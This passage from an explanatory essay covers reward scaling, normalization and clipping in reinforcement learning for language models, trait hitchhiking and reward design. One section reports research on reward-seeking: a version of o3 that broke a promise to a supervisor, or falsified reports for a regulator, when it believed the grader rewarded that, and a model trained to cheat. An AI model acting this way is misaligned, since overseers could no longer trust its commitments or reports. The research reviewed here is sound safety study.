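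Reinforcing the harmless failures can make sense, because when one program in eight deletes files, a harmless failure is better than the model's average result. As destructive programs become rare, most groups contain none, and in those groups a harmless failure again has a negative advantage. If 1% of programs are destructive, only about 8% of groups of eight contain one. But early training can still make some ways of failing more likely than others, which can affect what the model tries next.

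Clipping rewards at −1 gives a clearer signal about ordinary success because it restores a negative advantage for the harmless failures, as the table's second row shows. It also changes which policy is best. Suppose a bold method produces a working program 80% of the time and deletes files 20% of the time, while a cautious method works half the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. With a penalty of 10 for deleting files, the bold method earns −1.2 on average and the cautious one 0.5. Clipping reduces that penalty to 1, which raises the bold method's average to 0.6, so training favours it.

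### Combining several rewards

Designers often add up several rewards, such as one for correctness and another for style. The reward that varies most has the most influence, even after the program divides the total by its spread. In the next example, correctness earns 0 or 1 and style earns up to 10. The last two columns compare normalizing the sum with normalizing each reward separately before adding them.

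| Answer | Correctness | Style | Advantage, sum normalized | Advantage, each normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| C | 0 | 6 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| D | 0 | 8 | +1.39 | +0.34 |

When the program normalizes the sum of the rewards, it reinforces both wrong answers and discourages both correct ones. When it normalizes each reward separately, correctness and style have equal influence, and B, a correct answer with moderate style, ranks highest.

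GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO, normalizes each reward separately, which can preserve differences that normalizing the sum would erase. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail checks, and one answer fails both. Normalizing the sum gives the other answer an advantage of 1 whether it passes one check or both. Separate normalization gives it 1 for passing one check and 2 for passing both.

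The drawback of separate normalization is that the raw size of each reward no longer matters. If the designer in the style example gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, normalizing the sum would reinforce both correct answers and discourage both wrong ones, but separate normalization would leave the last column unchanged. To make correctness count for more, the designer would have to scale up the correctness advantages after normalization. Separate normalization can also amplify trivial differences. If style scores in a group ranged only from 5.00 to 5.01, they would have as much influence as scores ranging from 0 to 10.

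Another option is to limit a reward before adding it to the others. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, trained small language models to produce floor plans for apartment buildings. One reward came from a reward model trained on architects' preferences, whose score had no upper or lower limit. Other rewards, each between 0 and 1, came from automatic checks. A geometry check tested whether rooms overlapped or left gaps, and a function check tested such things as whether the apartments were large enough. The researchers passed the reward model's score through the function

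$$\hat R = \tanh\left(\frac{R}{\alpha}\right)$$

which keeps it between −1 and 1. They then trained a model with 600 million parameters using GRPO, with three runs for each value of α. The table gives some of the average results at the end of training.

| Treatment of the reward model's score | Geometry | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| α = 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| α = 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
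| α = 10 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

When the reward model's preference score had no limit, it rose to about 29 while the trained model kept producing plans with poor geometry. GRPO's normalization could not correct the imbalance between this score and the checks, because it divides both by the same number. The difference in geometry between runs with and without a limit was much larger than the run-to-run variation. The difference in function was less certain, because the runs without a limit varied widely.

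Tanh keeps plans in the same order of preference score but changes how much reward an improvement adds. With an α of 3, raising the score from 0 to 3 adds 0.76 to the reward, and raising it from 6 to 9 adds only 0.03. Once a plan's preference score is moderately high, improving its geometry therefore adds more reward than raising that score further. With an α of 10, the preference score keeps adding substantial reward over a wider range, which probably explains why geometry was worse.

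### Clipping rewards, advantages and probability ratios

Training code uses the word "clipping" for three operations with different effects. In the group with the file-deleting program, clipping rewards at −1 raises the baseline from −0.875 to 0.25, so training discourages the harmless failures instead of reinforcing them. Reward clipping can also change which policy is best, as it did with the bold and cautious methods.

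Advantage clipping comes after the baseline is subtracted and cannot change the sign of an advantage. Clipping the same group's advantages at −1 and 1 gives values of 0.54, 0.25 and −1. The harmless failures are still reinforced, but the destructive program is now discouraged less than half as strongly. The eight advantages now add up to 1.6 instead of zero, so the update tends to make whatever the model happened to write more likely.

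The early Atari agents also clipped prediction errors, which has a similar effect. Suppose an action earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 10 on average. If an algorithm treats every error above 1 as an error of 1, the reward of 100 raises the prediction no more than an error of 1 would. The prediction settles at about 0.11, where the rare increases balance the frequent decreases. An agent trained this way would prefer a certain reward of 1 to this action, even if the rewards themselves were not clipped.

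Ratio clipping does not alter rewards or advantages. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of answers, and ratio clipping limits how far those updates can profit from changing the policy. Let ρ be an action's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced the batch. In a language model, an action is usually a token, a word or piece of a word. The algorithm maximises

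$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ε is often 0.2 and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ above 1.2 brings no further gain, so the token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.8. At the first update from a batch, ρ is 1 for every token and the limit has no effect.

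A larger advantage does not change the limit set by ratio clipping. With plain gradient steps, it makes a token reach the limit sooner, so clipping can weaken the link between the size of a reward and the strength of reinforcement. How often this happens depends on the training run. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the limit usually applies to fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training.

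### Random rewards that improved a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards improved a model's performance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model initially solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Random rewards raised this by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers and 24.1 points for rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution.

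The model improved by 15 to 20 points whether an answer's chance of a random reward was 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. With no rewards at all, it did not change. Dividing by the spread helps explain how even the rarest rewards could have an effect. In a group of 16 answers with a single reward, the rewarded answer has an advantage of 3.9, however small the reward.

The training appeared to strengthen a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. About 61% of the answers with code were correct, a much higher rate than for answers without code. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. Llama and OLMo models, which did not have this useful habit, improved little with random rewards or got worse.

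When rewards are random, a good answer is as likely to earn one as a bad answer, so every answer has an expected advantage of zero. It is therefore not obvious why random rewards should strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues at first only suspected ratio clipping, but gave it as their explanation in a revision of February 2026. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2 percentage points before clipping applies, but a token with a probability of 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. This difference could favour whatever the model already does most often.

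When Shao and colleagues turned off ratio clipping in three ways, the runs did not reproduce the steady rise in accuracy and in the use of code over 650 steps. But runs without clipping also varied a great deal with the random seed, and some improved by chance. Luck in a few early samples can change a policy even when no behaviour earns more reward on average, as with the rats that came to prefer one of two equal juice levers.

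Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation. In their runs with the same model, ratio clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also trained a version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the gradients grew out of control and performance collapsed. They conclude that ratio clipping makes the model's answers less varied but provides no learning signal.

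They also calculate that the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because with random rewards the ordinary part changes direction from update to update and averages out, while even a small consistent bias from clipping could build up over hundreds of updates.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by an average of

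$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

compared with accurate rewards, before dividing by the spread. Above a success rate of 50%, this loss shrinks as the model gets better. But n(G − n)/G is also exactly the total that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. On average, then, random rewards leave them with no advantage at all, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but it does not explain why they improve.

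Another possibility is that the benchmark was in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This suggests that random rewards may have worked partly by making the model more likely to recall memorised answers. The review treats the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

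Some of the improvement may not have required training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer by saying it would use Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers should at least compare a trained model with the untrained model under a good prompt.

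## Whether reward size affects traits the reward does not measure

Training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code more often, although no reward depended on code. Animal breeders have long known of similar side effects. From 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not target it. A trait here is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity. The four views differ most on whether larger rewards change such traits more.

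### The Price equation for training

Give every output y a score s(y) for how much of the trait it has. The trait level T is the average score of the outputs that the model produces. A training update changes each output's probability, and ω(y) is the new probability divided by the old one. If the update also changes the scores by Δs, the new level is the average of ω(s + Δs) over the old outputs, so

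$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so ω averages 1 over the old outputs. That makes the first two terms equal to E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance, or selection term, is positive when the update favours outputs that have more of the trait. The transmission term covers changes in the trait score of a given output. It is zero for traits of the text itself, since a compliment is still a compliment after the update. It can be nonzero for internal traits, because the network may process the same text differently after an update.

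Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and compliments the user in 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An update raises the share of correct answers to 55%, so ω is 1.1 for correct answers and 0.9 for wrong ones. Compliments then rise from 50% to 51% of all answers, though no reward depended on compliments.

### Where reward size enters

The Price equation contains no reward. To bring reward in, we need to know how an update turns advantages into values of ω. The easiest case is natural policy gradient for a single prompt, where an average update raises each output's logit by the step size η times its advantage. For small steps, ω is then close to 1 + ηA, and

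$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,s) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,s) = \eta\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_s$$

Here ρ is the correlation between reward and trait, and σᵣ and σₛ are their standard deviations. The baseline drops out because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Reward size enters through σᵣ. In the example, ρ is 0.2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 one update adds half a percentage point to the share of answers with a compliment. If a correct answer earned 10 instead of 1, the update would add about 4.6 points. (The formula gives 5, but the step is no longer small.)

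GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, σᵣ, so the change per update becomes ηρσₛ. Compliments then increase by one point per update whether a correct answer earns 1 or 10.

In a neural network, learning from one output also changes the probabilities of others. For a small, plain gradient step,

$$\omega(y) \approx 1 + \eta\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,A(y')\,K(y,y')$$

where K(y, y′) is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y) and log π(y′). It measures how much reinforcing y′ also raises y. The outputs y and y′ can be answers to different prompts, so this term also governs how a trait spreads to situations that training never rewarded. Multiplying every advantage by ten still multiplies every departure of ω from 1 by ten. Adam cancels most of that effect, as it does for the trained behaviour itself.

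Faster selection does not necessarily produce more of the trait in the end. If the model in the example trains until it answers everything correctly, and the share of correct answers containing compliments stays the same, then 60% of its answers will contain compliments whatever the size of the reward. The multiplier affects how soon the model reaches that level. It changes the final level only if training stops early, or if large updates based on a few samples push different runs in different directions.

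The size of a reward relative to a penalty can change the direction of selection. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λs from the reward when a trait s is unwanted. The covariance of the new reward with the trait is Cov(r, s) − λVar(s), which is zero in the example when λ is 0.2. If a correct answer earned 10, the same penalty would barely slow the spread of compliments, and stopping it would require a λ of 2.

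### Hints that were often wrong

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulated policy that had 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also had a trait that had no effect on reward but was more common among good actions in some runs and among bad actions in others. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common in the first kind of run and less common in the second. The researchers varied how strongly the trait was correlated with quality and how common it was at the start, but they kept the reward function the same. A different reward size would have made no difference, because every reward was either 0 or 1 and their algorithm divided by the spread of the rewards.

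They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each question came with a suggested answer that the prompt attributed to another person. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They did three runs per condition, each with 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight answers per question.

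To measure how far the model followed bad advice, the researchers showed it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a given wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested something else. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For the other models, including the control group, changing the hint had almost no effect.

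A calculation suggests why the dividing line fell where it did. It assumes a model that guesses evenly among the four options. If a hint is right with probability h, following it earns h on average, and choosing any other option earns (1 − h)/3.

| Hints right in training | Average reward for following | Average reward for another option | Wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Almost no effect |
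| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Almost no effect |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Followed almost always |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Followed almost always |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Followed almost always |

Following hints earns more reward than guessing only if the hints are right more than a quarter of the time. A model that could already do most of the arithmetic might lose reward by following hints that were right half the time.

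This also means that following hints was a strategy that earned reward in training, whereas the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes only accompanied the tameness he bred for. The strategy failed when every hint was wrong, just as running right in CoinRun stopped working when the researchers moved the coin.

Changing the rewards for correct and wrong answers to 10 and 0, or to 1 and −5, would multiply all the differences between the two middle columns by the same positive number, so it could not change which of them are positive. But giving a larger reward for correct answers on questions where the hint is wrong could change whether the model starts to follow bad advice. For the guessing model, the initial pull towards hints would disappear if the reward for those answers were 3 times as large as for other correct answers when half the hints are right, 9 times as large when 75% are right and 27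 times as large when 90% are. GRPO's division would cancel the effect of this larger reward. Soubki and colleagues did not test either change to the rewards.

Soubki and colleagues' estimates from the Price equation matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033 in every condition. This shows that a few thousand sampled answers are enough to track the trait. It does not test a theory of why the trait spread, because the equation is an identity and the calculation uses each answer's probability after the update. The researchers themselves describe the method as accounting, not forecasting. On the test questions, following the hint could never have been correct, so anyone forecasting from reward would have expected hint-following to decline. It rose because the network carried over what it had learned from the training questions.

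### Internal features that rise with reward

The same researchers tracked traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during 20 GRPO updates on grade-school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They followed five features most active in correct answers, five most active in wrong ones, and five with no clear connection to correctness. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers after the one they measured.

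Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change was over by the third to fifth update, though the model's accuracy kept improving. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore indicated whether it would become more or less active, but not how long it would keep changing. The researchers compared features with different correlations and did not vary the reward.

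*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives possible examples of such features. The strongest respond to paragraph breaks, new lines, section headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with reward over training. Short training runs also raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format much more than the share that were correct in any format. The correlations are weak evidence of selection, though, because reward rises during training and any feature that also rises steadily will correlate with it.

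### Reward-seeking and the variety of training

Formatting is harmless. Researchers worry more about traits that affect a model's behavior across many tasks, such as a tendency to work out what earns reward and do it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

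The toy model of reward-seeking described earlier suggests that one of these pressures is the variety of training tasks. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 updates. A habit that is useful on only one task gets 1,000 updates in which to improve if training is split evenly among ten tasks, but only ten if it is split among 1,000. A strategy that carries over perfectly between tasks can improve with all 10,000 updates in both cases. In the same model, the overall scale of rewards favours neither the habit nor the strategy.

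*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the study of OpenAI's o3, provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. The researchers changed what each version of o3 believed about its grader, the program that scores a model's work, by training two copies on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents gave the grader one preference and the company's leadership the opposite one, while the other copy's documents swapped the preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking by the difference between the two copies' behaviour.

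In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it cannot finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often versions from early and late in o3's training broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

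Reinforcement learning made o3's honesty depend more on what the model believed would be rewarded, rather than simply making it less honest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' (2026) summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator.

The trend towards the grader also appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as which Python style to use for a loop. When the documents set users against the company's leadership without mentioning a grader, the preference stayed small and changed little, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its behaviour shifted by 86 points when it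 believed the grader preferred a style, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The o3 comparison provides little evidence about reward size because it varied the amount of training. With small, plain gradient steps, ten times as much training has the same effect as rewards ten times as large, which would suggest that larger rewards bring on reward-seeking sooner. But a large training run uses an optimizer and usually rescales rewards, and either can cancel the effect of larger rewards. The model also becomes more capable during the run and may get better at working out how graders behave.

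*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The trend did not appear. This comparison also varied only whether the model had received the training. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in so many ways that the two results cannot show which difference matters.

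### Training on beneficial traits

Useful traits can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the training, and a standard mixture of tasks made up the rest. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

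The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 alignment and safety tests not used in training, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. In a narrower version, where the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code and of deception. Here the reward did measure the traits, but only in one kind of conversation, and the traits spread to kinds it had not covered.

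The improvements also persisted through some attempts to undo them. According to the summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, prompts to adopt a harmful character had less effect on the model than on the comparison model. Further training on bad medical advice did much less damage to its behaviour outside medicine. But the comparison model in the second test had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general.

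In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 GRPO updates. They got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

These experiments varied the mix of training data, which has a closer connection to reward size than it may appear. When training draws on several sources of tasks, the average change in a trait for small, plain steps is roughly

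$$\Delta T \approx \eta \sum_k w_k\,c_k\,C_k$$

where w is the share of the data that comes from source k, c is a multiplier on that source's rewards, and C is the change per unit of step size that the source would cause on its own with a multiplier of 1. Only the product of w and c matters. Doubling the rewards on 5% of the data would therefore have about the same average effect as raising their share to 10% while keeping the balance among the other sources. If the algorithm divides by the spread of each group's rewards, c drops out and only the share remains.

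Even for plain steps, a larger multiplier is not fully equivalent to more data, because more data also adds variety and reduces noise, while a larger multiplier only enlarges the updates from the same examples. Still, 5% of the data can shift behaviour widely, so the relative size of rewards could plausibly do so too, in training that does not normalize away the differences in size.

### When the behaviour stays the same

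All of these studies measured a trait through selection or through its effects on behaviour. An agent can also change internally while its policy stays almost the same. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid for a reward of 1, discounted by the time taken. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in half the episodes and at a random place in the other half. In 79 of 104 runs, the mouse first learned to head for the corner wherever the cheese was, and only later learned to go to the cheese.

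The researchers then tested how hard it was to change each network's choices. They recorded the network's internal activity with the cheese on one side of the mouse, and again with the cheese on the opposite side. They then added increasing amounts of the difference to the first recording until the mouse turned away from the cheese. The amount needed was larger when the mouse was directly to the right of the cheese or below it, where heading for the corner had already worked. In the 79 runs, the gap between the amounts needed at these positions and at the other two grew from 0.11 to 0.18 after the mouse had learned to go to the cheese, although its policy hardly changed.

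If the policy does not change, ω is 1 for every output and the selection term in the Price equation is zero. Any change in how firmly the network holds to a choice must then come from the transmission term. A record of rewards and outputs would not show this change, which is a problem for any account of learned values based only on how strongly each output was reinforced.

The study's theory covers changes in the reward function, but its experiments varied only the starting positions of the mouse and the cheese. In one experiment, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse started directly to the right of it in 30% of episodes. The network came to treat that direction alone as a special case in 77 of 100 runs, compared with around 15% of runs when no direction was favoured. So the mix of starting positions affected the network's internal structure even though the same behaviour was best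 throughout.

The theory does have a consequence for reward size, which the researchers did not test. It describes an idealised learner that gives each setting w of the network's parameters a weight proportional to

$$e^{-n\,G(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

where n is the number of episodes seen, G is the regret, meaning how far the average score falls short of the best possible, and φ is the weight before any learning. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten, which has the same effect as seeing ten times as many episodes.

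Such a learner prefers simple policies at first and accepts a more complex one when the gain in reward justifies it. It favours the policy with the lowest value of nG + λ log n, where n is the number of episodes, G is the policy's regret and λ is its complexity. If always going to the corner has a regret of 0.1, and going to the cheese has no regret but a complexity 50 higher, the learner would switch to the cheese after about 4,200 episodes, or after about 420 if every reward were ten times larger. With a fixed number of episodes, reward size could therefore determine whether the agent ends up pursuing the corner or the cheese. Real networks learn by gradient steps rather than by this rule, so the calculation is only a guide to where an effect might appear.

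### An experiment that varies size alone

None of the studies discussed here changed only the size of an artificial agent's rewards and then tested what the agent pursued where training had not rewarded it. A small extension of the hint experiment could do this. Each training question would come with a suggestion from either adviser A or adviser B. Both advisers would be right half the time, on questions of the same difficulty, and only correct answers would earn a reward.

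The runs would differ only in the reward for a correct answer on each adviser's questions: 1 and 1, 10 and 10, 1 and 10, or 10 and 1. After training, with learning switched off, the researchers would give the model new questions on which the advisers suggested two different wrong answers, a choice it would never have faced in training. The fourth set of runs swaps the rewards used in the third so that the researchers could distinguish an effect of reward size from a preference for one adviser's name.

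The views predict different results.

| View | Rewards of 10 and 10, compared with 1 and 1 | Rewards of 1 for A and 10 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale makes no difference | No difference | No preference, because the best answer to each question is the same |
| Size sets the strength of reinforcement | Follows wrong hints more after equal training | Prefers B |
| Size counts only relative to expectation | No difference | No preference, if the model forms a separate expectation for each adviser |
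| Smaller rewards leave stronger attachments | Follows wrong hints less | Prefers A |

The training code would have to let reward size affect the updates. An algorithm that divides by the spread of the rewards would make all four sets of runs equivalent, which would ruin the main comparison but would be a useful check in a separate batch of runs. Adam would largely cancel the difference between rewards of 1 and 1 and rewards of 10 and 10, so that comparison needs plain gradient steps. A KL penalty would have to be left out because larger rewards would weaken it relative to the reward.

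Learning speed is harder to separate from strength of preference. If B's questions earn ten times as much, the model will learn to follow B sooner, and a test at that point would show a preference that further training might remove. The researchers should therefore test each model twice, once after a fixed number of updates and again when it follows both advisers equally often on questions with a single hint. A preference for B that appeared only in the first test would be an effect of learning speed. If it also appeared in the second test, reward size would have caused a difference that was not visible in the trained behaviour.

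The models would also start to write different answers during training, so they would learn from different answers. In a further set of runs, every copy could learn from the same recorded answers, with only the rewards changed. These recordings would gradually become less typical of what each copy would write, so these runs would supplement the main ones rather than replace them.

A finding of no preference would mean little if the model had learned to follow any hint regardless of who gave it. To rule this out, some runs should reward both advisers' questions equally but make A right 25% of the time and B 75%. If those models did not prefer B, the test could not detect a preference due to reward size either.

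The experiment would need many runs, because chance in early samples can give a single model a strong preference. If preferences varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 10 points with 80% power would take about 63 runs per condition. That many runs is feasible for a model with half a billion parameters and 100 updates per run.

The researchers could test whether any preference lasts by making every hint wrong, giving the same reward on all questions from then on, and counting how many updates each model needs to stop following each adviser. They could test whether it extends beyond arithmetic by having a user say something false about other subjects and checking whether models trained on larger rewards agree with the user more often.

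## Choosing reward sizes in light of both kinds of evidence

A designer choosing reward sizes can draw on results from animals and from training. An animal result is a guide only if the training algorithm shares the mechanism that produced it, which we can check by working through the update rules. This check gives predictions that experiments on trained agents could overturn.

### Which animal findings an algorithm would reproduce

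Suppose an agent earns 10 for running down a runway and 0 for staying put, and its critic has learned to predict 10 for running. The reward for running then drops to 1, and on every trial the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its prediction and the new reward. The first run has an advantage of 1 − 10 = −9. After ten trials the critic still predicts about 4.1, so the advantage is about −3.1. Running is still the better action, but for a while each run makes the next one less likely. If the agent starts with a 90% chance of running and a step size of 0.1, five runs in a row reduce that chance to 76%. After Crespi reduced his rats' food, they likewise ran more slowly than rats that had always received the smaller amount.

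The likeness is only partial, because Crespi found the dip in a group average, while here it would show up in individual agents but hardly at all in the average. Staying put now has an advantage of −10, so if an agent happens to stay on the first trial, its chance of running jumps to 98%. A baseline doesn't change the average update, so with small steps the frequent falls in the chance of running and the rare jumps nearly cancel across many agents, leaving a slight gain for running.

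The critic does account for another result, that rats show no contrast when a reward shrinks gradually. If the reward fell by 0.1 per trial, the advantage would never drop below −1. If the baseline is instead the mean of the current group, even a sudden drop in reward causes no dip. Eight runs that each earn 1 have advantages of zero, and if the agent stays put in one of the eight attempts, the other seven have a positive advantage.

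The test for range adaptation is the choice people got wrong in Bavard and colleagues' experiment, where they preferred the better 10-cent symbol to the worse €1 symbol. A policy-gradient agent with one logit per symbol should make the same mistake, with or without advantage normalization. Training raises the better symbol's logit in each pair and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the better 10-cent symbol ends up above the worse €1 symbol. Normalization matters when the agent chooses between the two better symbols. Late in training with small plain steps, it would pick the €1 symbol about 76% of the time, or 50% if the algorithm divides by the spread. An agent that chooses by its Q-values should get both comparisons right.

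A critic's predictions only partly match how Hulse's rats behaved in extinction. When the reward stops, a critic that predicts a larger reward produces larger negative advantages. This agrees with Hulse's finding that rats stopped running sooner after large meals than after small ones when every run had been rewarded. But the critic predicts the same pattern when only half the runs are rewarded, and in that case Hulse's rats persisted longer after large meals. The negative advantages also push the agent only towards indifference between running and staying put, because both fall short of the critic's prediction by the same amount.

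| Finding in animals or people | Policy with a slow critic | Policy with a group baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot after a sudden drop in reward | In individual agents | No |
| Best of a poor pair preferred to worst of a rich pair | Yes | Yes |
| Large constant reward abandoned sooner | Yes | No decline at all |
| Large occasional reward abandoned later | No, the reverse | No decline at all |
| Food valued more if first met when hungry | No counterpart | No counterpart |
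| Frustration becomes a cue to continue | No counterpart | No counterpart |

These rules don't include hunger or frustration. A starling came to prefer the key it had used when hungry, but an advantage of 6 has the same effect on an agent's parameters whatever the agent lacks at the time. A designer could, however, write something like hunger into the reward function.

### Relative sizes before overall scale

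Multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no effect in many training setups, but the relative sizes of rewards usually help determine which policy is best. It therefore makes sense to choose the relative sizes first.

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Text2Touch*, where they used language models to write reward functions for a four-fingered robot hand that had to rotate an object without dropping it. An earlier system, Eureka, had added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the language model wrote. But the written rewards varied widely in scale, so the same bonus could dominate one and be negligible in another. Field and colleagues instead gave the language model the success bonus and a penalty for ending early as variables it could scale.

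One study compared four kinds of prompt with five language models, generated 100 reward functions for each combination, and trained policies in simulation on the best one. When the language model couldn't scale the bonus and penalty, the simulated hand solved the task in 0% of episodes for all five models. When it could, and the prompt also listed every available variable, the solve rate was between 10% and 84%. Scaling alone was enough for only two of the five models. The original scheme had no separate penalty, so the comparison changed more than the proportions of the reward terms. Still, if the bonus was out of proportion to the other terms, multiplying the failed rewards by a constant would not have fixed them.

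People also get proportions wrong. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The aim is for it to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible. Each person chose four rewards, one for every combination of hunger and thirst.

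Of the experts, 53% submitted rewards whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. While 83% had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One expert, who had said "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important," gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for only thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry and 1 for neither. With these numbers, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time.

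Reward scale may well have affected another participant's result. This expert first tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. When Booth and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on each set, the first scored 138,092 and the second scored 1,031. The second set is roughly a hundred times the first, although the proportions changed too. Of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

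Training scores are a poor guide to choosing reward proportions because they depend heavily on the training setup. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a Q-learner did with each, once at a learning rate of 0.25 and once at 0.05. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11, where 1 would mean an identical order. It is safer to work out which behaviour a reward function favours before training.

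### Penalties for rare bad acts

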